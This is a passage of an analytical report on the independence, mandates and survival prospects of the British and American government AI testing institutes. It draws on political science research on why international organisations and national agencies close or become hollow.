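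Partnerships help only when the partners do real work with the organisation, want similar things and have substantial resources of their own. Lall judged 58 per cent of the FAO's partnerships to be purely symbolic. The FAO's remaining partners spent about seven times as much as the agency did, while the WFP's partners spent 82 times as much as the WFP.

Technical work also protects an organisation's autonomy, because governments struggle to overrule work they don't understand. Organisations whose staff did their own research scored about 0.7 points higher on autonomy in practice than those whose staff did not (standard error 0.24). *Making International Institutions Work* (Lall, 2023) extends the argument to 54 institutions and puts more weight on tasks that governments find hard to monitor. It also compares seven food and health bodies in detail, including the World Health Organization and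 the vaccine alliance Gavi.

The US centre's experience seems to only partly support the theory that highly technical work, such as AI testing, is hard for governments to control. It suggests that technical difficulty protects how testers do their work more than whether they can publish it, because an official who can't check a cyber evaluation can still order the testers not to release it.

AI companies are the institutes' most obvious allies, but their interests only partly match the institutes'. OpenAI, for example, has plenty of influence in Washington and has asked for a bigger budget for the US centre. An AI company may want a government tester to be well staffed and trusted, but would rather it didn't publish damaging results. For the same reason, although Lall's index counts outside income as independence, income from the companies an AI institute tests would make it less independent.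 Universities, security firms and foreign institutes are safer allies, though most of them have less money and influence.

### Who ran the US centre in 2026

The US centre stayed inside NIST throughout 2026, but the people in charge of it changed several times.

In April the centre got a new director, who lost the job within days, according to ABC News. At about the same time, Commerce Secretary Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage it: Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The invitation became public only on 12 October, when Reuters relayed a report by The Information that dated it to six months earlier.

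The next director, Chris Fall, was in charge in June, when the order to stop publishing reportedly came. He resigned after about three months, and his departure was confirmed on 20 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Since then, the head of NIST has run the centre as a second job.

Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, but by early November their questions had not changed the policy, and the centre was still not publishing its research.

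A plan emerged in October to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI. That month President Trump also named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as "AI czar" to coordinate AI policy across the government.

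The Associated Press story that ABC News carried on 8 November described a looser arrangement. Two former government officials, speaking anonymously, said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

If the dates are right, the White House was helping to run the centre about two months before the publishing stopped and about six months before the plan to move staff became public. Anyone relying on the organisation chart would therefore have noticed the change of control only months after the publishing stopped.

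### Lost independence or greater influence?

Critics read these events as a loss of independence. They told the Associated Press that political officials might soften or bury findings to please AI companies, which the government has largely left to police themselves. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, said the public hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such jobs. The reports stopped after the White House became involved, which supports the critics. Their view is also consistent with The Information's report that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross runs, refused to release documents about the voluntary testing framework.

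Others expect closeness to the president to help the centre. It sits two levels down in a department that mainly handles trade and industry, and an office in that position can run excellent tests whose results nobody important reads. If its officials work alongside the people who decide AI policy, those people might see its findings the same day.

Both readings could be correct, because they concern different things. A government that badly wants to know what a new model can do has good reason to keep its testers busy, and may also have good reason to keep their results secret. The centre could then run more tests and have more influence while the public learned nothing. Lall's theory is about principals who no longer want the work done, and there isn't much sign of that here, since the administration appears to want the information and dislike only the publicity.

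Some future events would help show which of the two readings is right. A permanent director with real technical standing, a larger budget or companies describing new tests by the centre would be signs of growing influence. If testers left and said that officials had changed their findings, that would confirm the critics' fear. The fear is reasonable, but so far the documented harm is that the centre has stayed silent, and there is no public evidence that anyone has altered a result.

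### The British institute is just as close to power

The British case suggests that closeness to the head of government does not necessarily ruin a testing institute. The AI Security Institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no separate legal existence. It also has closer ties to the Prime Minister's office than most directorates do.

Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she was leaving both full-time roles for personal reasons. She stayed on as the institute's vice-chair and as security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford University.

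Leung's work for the government went well beyond safety. In the same announcement, the AI minister credited her with securing an AI deal with Ukraine and establishing AI Growth Zones, areas where the government encourages companies to build data centres. She was therefore helping to attract the AI industry to Britain while leading the institute's technical work. If an American official had held both jobs, critics could have pointed to an obvious conflict of interest.

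Yet the institute publishes freely, and has even made public the accident in its own hacking tests.

The British government may have had less reason to interfere. Most of the results it has allowed the institute to publish concern American companies' products, and they support a Prime Minister who wants to be seen taking AI risk seriously. In Washington, a bad result reflects on companies that the administration counts on to keep the country ahead of China. British ministers could silence the institute as easily as American officials silenced the centre, because its founding document leaves publication to the institute's discretion and the institute answers to the ministry. The institute's freedom to publish therefore depends on what ministers currently want, and it has no known legal protection.

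### Legal status, publication or secure leadership

Independence can mean that an institute is a separate legal entity, controls what it publishes, or has leaders whom politicians can't easily remove. The two institutes differ on only some of these.

| | British institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Part of a ministry | Part of a ministry's measurement agency |
| Link to the head of government | Technology chief also advised the Prime Minister until September 2026 | Two White House officials invited to help manage it since about April 2026 |
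| Publication | Frequent, including unwelcome results | No public reports on leading models since June 2026 |
| Leadership in 2026 | Technology chief left and became vice-chair | One director out within days, the next resigned, acting head since |

Legal status is much the same for both institutes, so it can't explain why one publishes and the other doesn't. Closeness to the head of government can't explain it either. This compares only two cases, but it counts against the idea that an institute has to be at arm's length from politicians to be active.

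Insecure leadership is a more plausible reason that the US centre stopped publishing, though the dates don't fit neatly. The centre had a director at the time, so a vacancy can't have been the cause. The sudden exit in April may still have mattered, because someone who takes a job days after a predecessor lost it will probably think hard before defying their superiors. Losing a leader seems to do less damage when it doesn't look like a punishment. Britain's institute published its hardest hacking test two months after its chief technology officer left.

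Control over publication is the most important of the three for outsiders, but it is hard to use in a forecast. When an institute stops publishing, it has obviously lost that control, but by then it is too late to predict. More useful evidence would be who has to approve a report before its release. If an institute's director can release results without asking a minister, a change of government is less likely to silence it. A rule that results must come out within a fixed period, such as ninety days, unless the director gives a written reason would be stronger still. There is no public sign that either institute has such a rule.

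Legal protection for independence might work better for a national institute than Lall's findings suggest. Lall thinks formal rules fail internationally largely because no authority can force states to obey them, but courts and legislatures can constrain a national government. The bill that a House committee approved in June would write the US centre into law, which would at least make it harder to abolish quietly.

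Even so, such protection works slowly, as the fight over the testing framework shows. The Protect Democracy Project, the nonprofit that sued under the Freedom of Information Act, has not received the key documents despite its September agreement with the administration. A court may eventually order their release, but by then the companies will probably have replaced the models the framework was for.

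## Is a narrow mandate safer than a broad one?

Narrow mandates don't seem to be safer than broad ones in general. An organisation's field matters more, since technical bodies have lasted longer than those dealing with economics or security. There is some evidence, though, that very ambitious trade agreements fail more often. In 2025 the British and American AI safety institutes both moved from "safety" towards security, and only one later went quiet, so the change of mandate alone can't explain the difference.

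### The case for each

A narrow mandate is easier to fulfil. An institute that only tests whether AI models can break into computer networks needs one kind of specialist, and after a year anybody can ask whether it ran the tests. An institute that must also fund research, write standards and advise ministers has to hire for all of those jobs, and it can neglect the hardest one while looking busy with the rest.

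A broad mandate helps an organisation when its original purpose fades. The Association of Tin Producing Countries, which dealt with a single metal, lasted only from 1983 to 2001. The OEEC was nearly as specialised, and it recovered from the end of the Marshall Plan only after its members turned it into the OECD and gave it several new kinds of work. Gray concluded from this case that varied work makes an organisation less dependent on any one function.

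A mandate can be broad because it covers many subjects, because it aims for a deep change in one subject, or because it is so vague that almost anything fits. A monetary union, for example, covers few subjects but is extremely ambitious. Researchers have measured these qualities separately, and the results differ.

### Ambitious trade agreements

In the 2018 study of seventy trade bodies, Gray scored each agreement from 1 to 4 by how much economic integration it proposed. Free-trade areas scored lowest, followed by customs unions and common markets, then monetary unions. The scale measures depth, so it can't show whether covering more subjects is risky.

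In the full model, each step up the scale multiplied the odds of being dead rather than alive by about 1.9 (coefficient 0.647, standard error 0.28). Going all the way from a free-trade area to a monetary union would multiply those odds by about seven. Each step multiplied the odds of being a zombie rather than alive by about 1.5 (coefficient 0.409, standard error 0.25), but that coefficient is only 1.6 times its standard error, so the true effect could be zero.

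The estimated effects of ambition on whether organisations close and on whether they become hollow are similar, and each estimate is uncertain enough that the real effects could be the same size. The estimates therefore don't show that ambition causes organisations to close without making them hollow.

The link with death is also fragile, because it appears only in the model that includes both autonomy and the attractiveness of the headquarters city. When Gray left out the city's attractiveness, the coefficient fell to 0.158 (standard error 0.33), and when she left out autonomy, it was practically zero. Those two models also used more data, so the stronger result could be a quirk of the first model's smaller sample.

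Gray judged a monetary union and a free-trade area by the same criteria, their meetings and a trade model, so a higher standard does not explain why ambitious agreements failed more often. They may have failed because their members had promised more than they were willing to do.

For an AI safety institute, the nearest equivalent to deeper integration would be moving from testing models to deciding whether companies may release them. Neither the British nor the American institute has that power.

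### Technical work lasts longer

*Death of international organizations* found that mandate breadth had no clear effect on survival. It compared narrow and medium mandates with broad ones, and technical and general-purpose bodies with economic ones. In the table, a figure below 1 means a lower death rate than the comparison group's. The figure in brackets is the size of the estimate divided by its standard error.

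| Kind of mandate | All deaths | Deaths that left no successor |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow rather than broad | 0.58 (1.3) | 1.33 (0.4) |
| Medium rather than broad | 0.44 (1.8) | 0.90 (0.2) |
| Technical rather than economic | 0.60 (2.1) | 0.47 (2.3) |
| General-purpose rather than economic | 0.44 (1.7) | 0.55 (0.8) |

Only the technical row passes the usual threshold of about 2. The estimate for narrow mandates changes direction between the two columns, as one would expect if breadth made little difference. General-purpose bodies may also do well, but that estimate is too uncertain to rely on.

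Many of the oldest surviving international organizations are narrow and technical, such as the International Telecommunication Union, founded in 1865, and the Universal Postal Union, founded in 1874. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni points out that such bodies were very useful in practice but had little effect on the balance of power. When technical bodies end, they tend to merge or hand their work to a successor, because governments still need that work done.

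However, a technical subject can become political. European states founded a conference in 1882 to standardise their railways so that rolling stock could cross borders. The First World War made railways essential for moving troops, and Germany and France fought for control of the conference. It survived the war and gained members, but it was practically deadlocked from 1914 until it dissolved in 1938. Counting only dissolutions would miss those years of deadlock. AI testing could also become political, because a good measurement of a model's hacking ability is useful to armies as well as to safety researchers.

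Debre and Dijkstra found some support for breadth. In one version of their model, the coefficients imply that bodies with a specific task were less likely to die than general-purpose ones for roughly their first nine years, and more likely to die after that. This makes sense if a clear task helps a new organisation get started but eventually becomes obsolete. But the shift with age was significant in only that version, so nine years is a very rough figure.

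The same study checked whether founding treaties were precise about the policy area and the measures to take. Bodies with vague treaties died at a bit over a third of the rate of those with precise ones, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. If the effect is real, a vague mandate could protect an organisation that does very little, because nobody can show that it has failed.

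### Four Caribbean organisations

Gray's 2026 policy brief compares four Caribbean organisations whose members faced similar difficulties: small markets, small civil services and little trade with one another. Many members belonged to more than one of the organisations.

| Organisation | Mandate | Outcome, in Gray's view |
|---|---|---|
| West Indian Federation, 1958 | Political union of ten territories | Dead by 1962 |
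| CARICOM, 1973 | Long list, from trade and health to security and courts | Moves between life, change and stagnation |
| Organisation of Eastern Caribbean States (OECS), 1981 | Economic cooperation, including a monetary union | Alive |
| Association of Caribbean States (ACS), 1994 | Regional integration at first, then a few practical subjects | Surviving by adapting, but never very active |

At first sight, these cases are good evidence for narrow mandates. The federation attempted the most and collapsed within four years, after its members quarrelled over money, representation and the location of the capital. The OECS had a narrower mandate than CARICOM and has done better.

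But the OECS differs from CARICOM in other ways. It has fewer members, and they are closer together and more alike, with shared administrative traditions. It also has a stronger secretariat, and its regional institutions can draft laws for the member states. Any of these could explain its success. Comparing four organisations cannot isolate the effect of the mandate, because the only one with a focused mandate also has these other advantages.

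The ACS is a better test because it narrowed its mandate while remaining the same organisation. Governments founded it out of fear that NAFTA and Mercosur, the trade blocs to the north and south, would leave the Caribbean behind. Its large and varied membership could not agree on much, and other bodies already did much of what it wanted to do. So it gave up on economic integration and concentrated on tourism, transport, trade procedures and disaster management. Gray thinks the narrower mandate kept it going, but it never built a strong bureaucracy or became very active.

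CARICOM's more successful specialised agencies have clearer mandates than the community as a whole but serve the same governments, so differences between members matter less in this comparison. The agencies may still have better funding or staff, and Gray notes that their output varies.

The OECS also complicates the result on ambition. Its monetary union would earn the top score on Gray's 2018 scale, yet Gray considers it the most consistently active of the four.

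### When several bodies do the same work

A broad mandate is more likely to overlap with another organisation's. Overlap could be dangerous if rival bodies compete for money and staff, but the evidence for this is weak. The number of economic organisations in a region had no detectable effect on zombie status, and Gray found that the link between this number and organisational death was also too weak to distinguish from chance (0.187, standard error 0.18).

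Debre and Dijkstra found no effect of competition on death either. In some versions of their model, organisations with more rivals were more often replaced by a successor, but the evidence was borderline and the data contained only 16 replacements.

Overlap may even help organisations survive, according to *Institutional overlap and the survival of intergovernmental organisations* (Reinsberg, 2024), which used data on 534 organisations. Reinsberg recorded which of nine subjects each organisation covered, such as health or finance, and which of eight tasks it performed, such as setting standards or providing funds. For each pair of organisations, he scored the similarity of their subjects and of their tasks, then multiplied the two scores.

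The similarity score is the number of items two bodies share, divided by the square root of the product of their item counts. If one body gathers information and sets standards, and another does both and also provides funds, they share two tasks and their task score is 2 ÷ √(2 × 3), or about 0.82. Their overlap is also 0.82 if they cover exactly the same subjects, which gives a subject score of 1, and zero if they have no subjects in common.

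Reinsberg then averaged each organisation's overlap with the organisations that already existed when it was founded. The estimated chance of survival was 57.5 per cent at the lowest overlap in the sample and 89.7 per cent at the highest. The difference between two typical organisations would be much smaller.

Overlap was linked to survival only when the organisations shared members, and mainly when those members included many of the most powerful states. Reinsberg suggests the reason is forum-shopping, in which a government takes an issue to whichever body is most likely to give it the answer it wants. This would give powerful states a reason to keep several similar bodies open. He acknowledges that his tests don't prove overlap causes survival.

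Bodies that governments keep as spare options might easily become hollow, so Reinsberg also used Gray's data to look for zombies among 43 regional organisations. Overlap between organisations was associated with more zombies where weaker states were in charge and fewer where powerful states were. Gray's headline shares don't show how many organisations were ever zombies, but in this small sample about 35 of the 43 (81 per cent) had been zombies in at least one year. Periods of hollowness are therefore normal for trade bodies, and many recover.

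These findings probably don't apply to national AI safety institutes. Many states usually have to agree to close an international organisation, and a few that find it useful can keep it open. The US government can close its centre on its own, and it could let the centre decline if NIST's new evaluation platform or an intelligence agency gave it the same information.

### What governments ask AI institutes to do

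The institutes do at least five kinds of work, and each can become hollow in its own way.

| Kind of work | Where it is prominent | How it could become hollow |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Britain, United States | Tests stop, or nobody important sees the results |
| Standards and guidance | Japan, United States, increasingly Britain | Documents appear, but no tester uses them |
| Research funding | Canada | Grants continue, but the institute has no testers of its own |
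| Promotion of industry | United States | Help for companies crowds out unwelcome findings |
| Advice on law | European Union | Guidance continues, but nobody checks what models can do |

This classification is rough, because an institute can do several of these at once and little public information exists about the smaller ones. France's institute is especially hard to classify, because it coordinates other bodies that may do the testing themselves.

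A mandate for testing is probably the easiest kind to check, but also the hardest to keep fulfilling. Guides to testing stay useful for a while and grants can run for years, but test results go out of date with each new generation of models. If a government adds work such as writing guides and awarding grants to a testing institute's mandate, the institute will always have something to publish, which makes it less likely to go dormant but more likely to become an office that mostly produces documents.

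A broad mandate can also protect the testing itself. When Britain's institute stopped its riskiest hacking tests in August 2026, it still had other work, including studying whether AI models are becoming harder to monitor. An institute that ran only hacking tests would have looked dormant for weeks.

### How the British and American mandates changed

The British institute began in 2023 with four areas of testing, one of which was the effects of AI on society, including bias. In February 2025, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government also created a team there to study criminal uses of AI, such as fraud and child abuse.

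The institute's recent work is broader than its new name suggests. It has studied how AI models persuade people and built a test of whether models disclose that they are AI. The government has also given it work on technical standards. Part of the extra money announced in October 2026 is for this work, and the Prime Minister wants the institute to help shape international standards.

The American mandate also changed when the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI in June 2025. The Commerce Department told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks. It also made the centre the AI industry's main contact in government and asked it to assess foreign AI systems and resist burdensome foreign regulation of American companies. The centre now had more purposes, even though it had fewer risks to study. Its evaluation of DeepSeek's models that September fitted the new instructions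 well.

Both institutes moved towards security within a few months of each other and gained new duties. A year later, the American institute had reportedly been ordered to stop publishing reports on leading models, while the British one was publishing more than ever. Neither a narrower list of risks nor a wider set of purposes explains that difference.

The move towards security may still have made it easier to justify not publishing test results. Governments rarely publish everything they know about weapons, and an official can defend withholding a report on national security more easily than one on bias. If so, the subject of a mandate affects what the public sees more than whether the tests happen.

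### Does a new name mean decline?

Gray observed that hollow organisations often rename themselves. Central American governments used three names for their integration schemes while changing little about the membership or mandate. But successful organisations get new names too. The European Economic Community became the European Union, and the GATT, a trade agreement with a small organisation around it, grew into the World Trade Organization.

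Renaming is a useful warning only if hollow organisations do it more often than active ones, and Gray gives examples rather than rates. Suppose 40 per cent of hollow organisations and 30 per cent of active ones change their names in a given period. A forecaster who starts with a 20 per cent chance that an institute is hollow should raise it only to 25 per cent after a name change.

Governments also have good reasons to relabel work they want to continue. Dijkstra and colleagues note that states may prefer a new institution with no formal link to the old one because they want a fresh start without reminders of past deadlock.

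A better test is whether the mandate, staff and output changed along with the name. The national AI institutes have had three renamings so far:

| New name | Change in the mandate | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, February 2025 | Less on bias, more on crime and security | More staff and harder tests |
| CAISI, June 2025 | Fewer risks, more help for industry | Tests continued, and public reports on leading models reportedly stopped a year later |
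| CAISSI, 2026 | None apparent from the name change | No public reports on leading models |

(The Network also changed its name and focus in December 2025, but whether it is active is a separate question.)

The third case has another new name and no obvious new work, which makes it look most like Central America. However, the name is almost no evidence about the centre, because it came from the government-wide switch to "super intelligence".

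The British and American institutes were both renamed in 2025. The new name was not a sign of decline in Britain. For a year it did not seem to be one in the United States either, as the American centre tested DeepSeek's models and found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

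## Is the outcome settled when an institution is founded?

Founding decisions affect how long an institution lasts, but they don't settle whether it stays active. For national agencies, who takes power later seems to matter at least as much. The British and American AI safety institutes have both outlived the governments that founded them, and the new governments treated them very differently.

### Weak on purpose

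Hollow trade organisations tend to have unattractive headquarters and, less clearly, little autonomy. Good staff and independence may keep the others active. But governments may also give few staff and little power to an organisation they want little from, in which case it does little because its founders never meant it to do more.

A made-up example shows how differences between founders could make staff size look more important than it is. Suppose a hundred organisations exist, and half of them have founders who are serious about the work. Serious founders provide a large staff 80 per cent of the time, and 80 per cent of their organisations stay active whatever the size of the staff. For the other founders, both figures are 20 per cent. Of the fifty organisations that end up with a large staff, 34 stay active, compared with 16 of the fifty with a small staff. A researcher would conclude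 that staff size matters a great deal, although in this example it makes no difference.

A forecaster could still use staff numbers, because they are a good clue to what the founders wanted. But a government that tried to revive one of these hollow organisations by hiring more people would waste its money.

The political scientist Terry Moe made a related argument about American agencies in 1989. A new agency usually has opponents, and they get a say in its design. In Gray's summary, factions that disagree about what the agency should do each lobby for their own interests, and the compromise is an agency that is dysfunctional on purpose. Moe also thought that founders try to protect the agency from their successors because they expect to lose power one day. Lewis (2002) takes up this point in *The Politics of Agency Termination*.

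At least some founders of Moe's agencies wanted them to work. In *Hostage to Norms*, Dimitrov (2005) describes a body that governments deliberately left without the power to make decisions. They created the United Nations Forum on Forests after repeatedly failing to agree on a policy against deforestation. Dimitrov attributes this to a norm that governments should tackle environmental problems together, which would make it embarrassing to abandon the talks with nothing to show for them.

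An empty institution can also be useful to governments that don't want to act. In an interview for the Ecopolitics Podcast's *Multilateral Agreements and Institutions in Global Ecopolitics* (2021), Dimitrov said states use such bodies as an excuse to say "We don't need anything else". If so, a hollow institution can be worse than none, because it takes the place of one that might have worked.

### How far Gray answers the objection

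Gray doubted that governments would set up an organisation they expected to fail, since nothing obliges them to create one. Even failed organisations usually began with good intentions. The Mano River Union, for example, grew out of a "deep friendship" between the presidents of Liberia and Sierra Leone.

The forest forum is a counterexample, since governments took the trouble to create a body without powers. Gray is probably right about most trade organisations, but we can't assume founders always want results.

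Her point that Georgetown declined only after CARICOM's founding is stronger, because it means the later staffing problems can't have been part of the founders' plan. However, this covers only staffing, one of her two explanations. The other is autonomy, and founders know how much of it they are handing over. Scoring autonomy in practice doesn't solve this, since governments that want a weak organisation can also keep it weak in practice.

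Gray controlled for how similarly an organisation's members vote at the United Nations. In her full model, organisations whose members voted alike were less likely to be dead (coefficient −4.377, standard error 1.97), but there was no clear link with being a zombie (1.505, standard error 2.51). She calls the first result significant across her models, but in the other two versions of the main model the estimate is about the size of its standard error or smaller.

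The control is sensible but too indirect to settle the matter. Two countries can vote the same way on disarmament and the Middle East without caring whether their customs union works. A better control would record what each government wanted from the organisation when it joined, but that would be very hard to find out for seventy organisations. So the objection still has some force, more for autonomy than for location.

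Gray also thought Moe's argument might fit domestic agencies better than international ones. AI safety institutes are domestic agencies, so the objection is more serious for them than for the trade bodies she studied.

### What ends national agencies

Many government agencies end, although people often assume they last forever. Lewis used the federal government's official manual to track 426 US agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and 251 of them (59 per cent) had ended by the end of 1997. (The article gives 62 per cent, which doesn't match its own counts.) An agency counted as ended if it disappeared along with its work, or if its name, location and functions all changed.

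Lewis used the same kind of model as the studies of international organisations. These are the results for some of the conditions:

| Condition | Rate of closure multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Congress created the agency by law | 0.5 |
| The president is from a different party than the founding president | 1.7 |
| One party holds both the presidency and Congress | 2.0 |
| The country is at war | 2.6 |
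| The founders meant the agency to be temporary | 3.7 |
| The agency has its own line in the budget | 0.9 (could easily be no effect) |

The risk is greatest when one party has lost both the presidency and Congress to the other since the agency's founding. Lewis puts the increase at 236 per cent, which looks too low. Effects in this kind of model multiply, and the printed coefficients imply a rate nearly five times as high as it would be without either loss.

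Agencies that produce unwelcome information can be abolished. The Bureau of Agricultural Economics annoyed members of Congress with its predictions about cotton prices, and Southern conservatives with a community survey in Mississippi. When Eisenhower became president, his agriculture secretary abolished the bureau and gave its work to two other agencies. An AI safety institute could face a similar risk, because its main product is information that somebody powerful may dislike.

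A law may protect an agency less than it appears to, because an agency with enough support in Congress to get a law passed might have survived without one. But a law also makes closure harder directly, since ending the agency normally takes another act of Congress. Lewis's estimate combines the effect of the law with the effect of political support.

Ministers in Britain can usually close an agency without new legislation. *The Politics of Agency Death*, a study of British executive agencies between 1989 and 2012, found that ministers tend to close agencies that previous ministers created, especially those that get a lot of media attention. Whether an agency met its targets had no detectable effect on its chances of survival. Agencies that relied less on government budgets were somewhat less likely to be closed. If this applies to the British AI institute, testing AI systems well will not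 protect it from a minister who wants to start something new.

### When a new agency is most at risk

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, asked at what age agencies are most likely to close. They expected politicians to wait before closing a new agency, because closing one is difficult and hard to reverse. A new agency may turn out to be incompetent or to pursue its own goals, but politicians mostly learn this from rare events such as scandals and disasters, so they need time to judge it. An older theory, by contrast, held that the risk of closure is highest at the start and falls steadily as an agency makes allies.

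The results fit this account fairly well. The study used 395 of the agencies in Lewis's data. In its most flexible model, the risk of closure peaked between the second and fifth years, and the odds of closure in the fifth year were about twice those in the first. That difference could be chance, since one this large would appear about one time in ten even if the risk were the same in both years. But in two other models, which assume a smoother curve, the risk also rose at first and peaked between five and twelve years.

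Carpenter and Lewis also found that agencies closed less often when the government had a large deficit, even though politicians usually justify closures as a way to save money. Closing an agency costs money at first, because employees need severance pay and some other office usually has to take over the work.

How an agency was created also mattered in this study. Agencies created by Congress closed at about a third of the rate of those created by executive order, and agencies created by departmental order closed at about two-thirds of the executive-order rate. This doesn't independently confirm Lewis's result, though, because the two studies share most of their data.

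### Sixty-three bodies from the New Deal

The New Deal comes closer to a test in which the founders are the same. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) studied 63 federal organisations that began in President Roosevelt's first term, between 1933 and 1936. All were founded under the same president and a Democratic Congress, in response to an economic crisis.

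Nineteen of them lasted five years or less, twenty lasted at least fifty, and sixteen were still running in 2007. Founders with similar politics created both short-lived and permanent agencies, partly because they wanted different things from different bodies. The eight relief organisations lasted about eight years on average, since their job was to deal with an emergency. However, the eleven organisations with a fixed end date did not close significantly sooner than the rest.

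Boin and colleagues recorded each organisation's design in its first two years and then tracked how long it survived. Organisations created by law lasted 37 years on average, and the others 23. But after controlling for other differences, the study found no clear effect of a founding law. It included only 47 closures, so it could easily have missed an effect. In the simpler of its two models, the margin of error is just wide enough to include the halving that Lewis found.

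Independence raised the risk of closure for young organisations and lowered it for older ones. The estimates imply that a two-year-old organisation outside any existing department was about three times as likely to close as one of the same age inside a department, while a twenty-year-old one was only about a fifth as likely. The effect reversed at about five and a half years, though with so few closures that figure could be off by several years. A young agency may need a parent department to defend it, and an older one may do better without a parent that can reorganise it, but this explanation is a guess.

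Being close to the president showed the opposite pattern in one version of the model. It helped at first but became a liability after about four years. This estimate is weaker, but it gives some support to the view that working near the head of government can help a young institute.

In the fullest model, New Deal bodies closed at a higher rate when Republicans controlled the House, which is consistent with Lewis on the importance of elections. A Democratic president and Congress closed 83 per cent of the bodies that ended, but Democrats held both branches when most of these organisations existed, and more than half of all 63 had closed before Republicans regained either branch. Counting the closures under each party is misleading unless we also count how many agencies each party had the chance to close.

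*Do Adaptation and Selection Affect the Survival of Public Organizations?*, by Kuipers, van Witteloostuijn and colleagues, examined 142 independent US agencies and found that fundamental changes to an agency's goals after its founding had no significant effect on its survival. CORDIS's *Who gets to live forever?*, a report on an EU-funded project about international organisations, likewise found little evidence that flexible rules help them survive. Both findings are about survival, so an agency could still become more active by changing its goals.

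### One government instead of many

None of these studies of national agencies measures activity, so we have no equivalent of Gray's 38 per cent for such agencies. We know that 59 per cent of the agencies Lewis studied ended, but not how many of the survivors were hollow.

Some of the research on international organisations still applies to a national institute. Difficult tests require skilled people, and an institute that loses them will struggle in any political system. The findings on autonomy are harder to apply. Staff of the World Food Programme could win approval for projects that the United States opposed, because other members supported them, but staff of a national institute have no other governments to turn to.

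A government can close its own agency without asking any others, so a national agency is probably more likely to be closed than an international organisation, and less likely to stay hollow for long. The American results are consistent with this, since agencies closed about half as often when different parties held the presidency and Congress and more people had to agree.

Elections also affect national agencies much more than international organisations. The member states that founded an international organisation often still run it decades later, and an election in one country changes only one member. A single election can replace the government that controls a national agency. Moe and Dimitrov's objection therefore weakens with time for national agencies, because once the founders' opponents are in charge, the founders' wishes matter less and the current government's matter more.

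National agencies also depend on a single budget, which the legislature can cut in any year. In 1995 a new Republican majority in Congress refused to fund the US Bureau of Mines, which had existed since the early twentieth century. The bureau closed within three months, and more than 1,200 people lost their jobs. An international organisation that loses one member's contribution can ask the others for more.

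The effect of size may also differ between international organisations and American agencies. CORDIS concludes that staff resources are especially important to how long international organisations survive. Lewis found no clear protection for American agencies big enough to have their own line in the budget or, in another version of the model, for those with larger budgets. The two findings don't strictly conflict, because one concerns staff and the other budgets, but they are a reason not to assume that the British institute is safe because it is large.

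The American evidence also leaves out the agencies most like AI safety institutes. Lewis excluded research bodies, purely advisory bodies, and offices too small to appear in the government's manual. The US AI centre does research, mostly gives advice and is a small office inside NIST, so Lewis might have excluded it on all three grounds. Greasley and Hanretty (2016) point out that statistical research on agency closures has used American data, so its findings are even harder to apply to an institute in Tokyo or Paris.

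### How the AI institutes began

The British and American institutes started in similar ways. Their governments announced them around the time of the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and neither has its own founding law.

| | British institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Government decision | Government decision; a House committee approved a bill to put it into law in June 2026 |
| Occasion | Bletchley Park summit | The same summit |
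| What it started with | An existing taskforce with its own researchers | A new unit inside an existing measurement agency |
| First change of governing party | July 2024, Conservative to Labour | January 2025, Democratic to Republican |
| What the new government did | Kept it, renamed it and enlarged it | Kept it, renamed it and changed its duties |

Institutes founded around a summit are a worry, because summits give governments a reason to announce something. South Korea's and Canada's institutes began in the same month as the Network's first meeting. France launched its institute, and India announced one, just before an AI summit they co-chaired in Paris. The timing suggests that international expectations played a part, as they did with the forest forum.

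The British institute was announced at a summit, yet it became the most active of the institutes. Summits give officials a deadline, which can speed up a project they already want. Unlike the others, the British institute had a working team in government before the announcement. It is more useful to ask whether an institute had staff and money when it was announced than whether it was announced at a summit.

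Support from more than one party is harder to see at the founding. In Britain, Labour kept an institute that had been a Conservative prime minister's personal project and gave it more to do. In the United States, the Trump administration kept a body that the Biden administration had founded, and a Republican-majority House committee voted to put it into law. Both parties in each country seem to want someone in government testing AI, though they may disagree about what the testers should study and who should see the results.

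Lewis's model gives a rough idea of how likely the US centre was to close after the 2024 election. The centre faced an unfriendly president, and one party held both the presidency and Congress. In the model, these two conditions together roughly triple the rate of closure. The average agency in the data had about a 4 per cent chance of closing in any year, so the centre's risk would be around 12 per cent a year, or a little over 20 per cent across 2025 and 2026. Its survival is therefore not surprising. This estimate is only a guide, since Lewis would probably have left the centre out of the data.

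Whether the centre survived depends partly on the definition of survival. By Lewis's stated rule, it survived the changes of June 2025 because it stayed inside NIST. Kuipers and colleagues, however, describe Lewis as counting a change of name and function as the end of an agency. On that reading, the US AI Safety Institute ended less than two years after it was founded, and a different agency replaced it. Yet the centre kept testing and publishing much as before for the next year, which nobody would have predicted from either label.

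South Korea is a third case. Its institute opened under President Yoon, and an opposition candidate won the presidency in June 2025. The country still belonged to the Network at the end of that year. Japan and Canada have changed prime ministers since founding their institutes, but the same party stayed in power, so they are a weaker test.

Three institutes have survived a change of party, which is encouraging but weak evidence. Even if such a change closed 60 per cent of institutes, all three would survive about 6 per cent of the time. The British and American institutes are also only about three years old, an age at which Carpenter and Lewis found the risk of closure highest.

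The founders' intentions can't explain much of what has happened to either institute since. The officials who reportedly stopped the American reports had no part in founding the centre, and the ministers who enlarged the British institute were in opposition when it began.

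## How much depends on access to companies' models?

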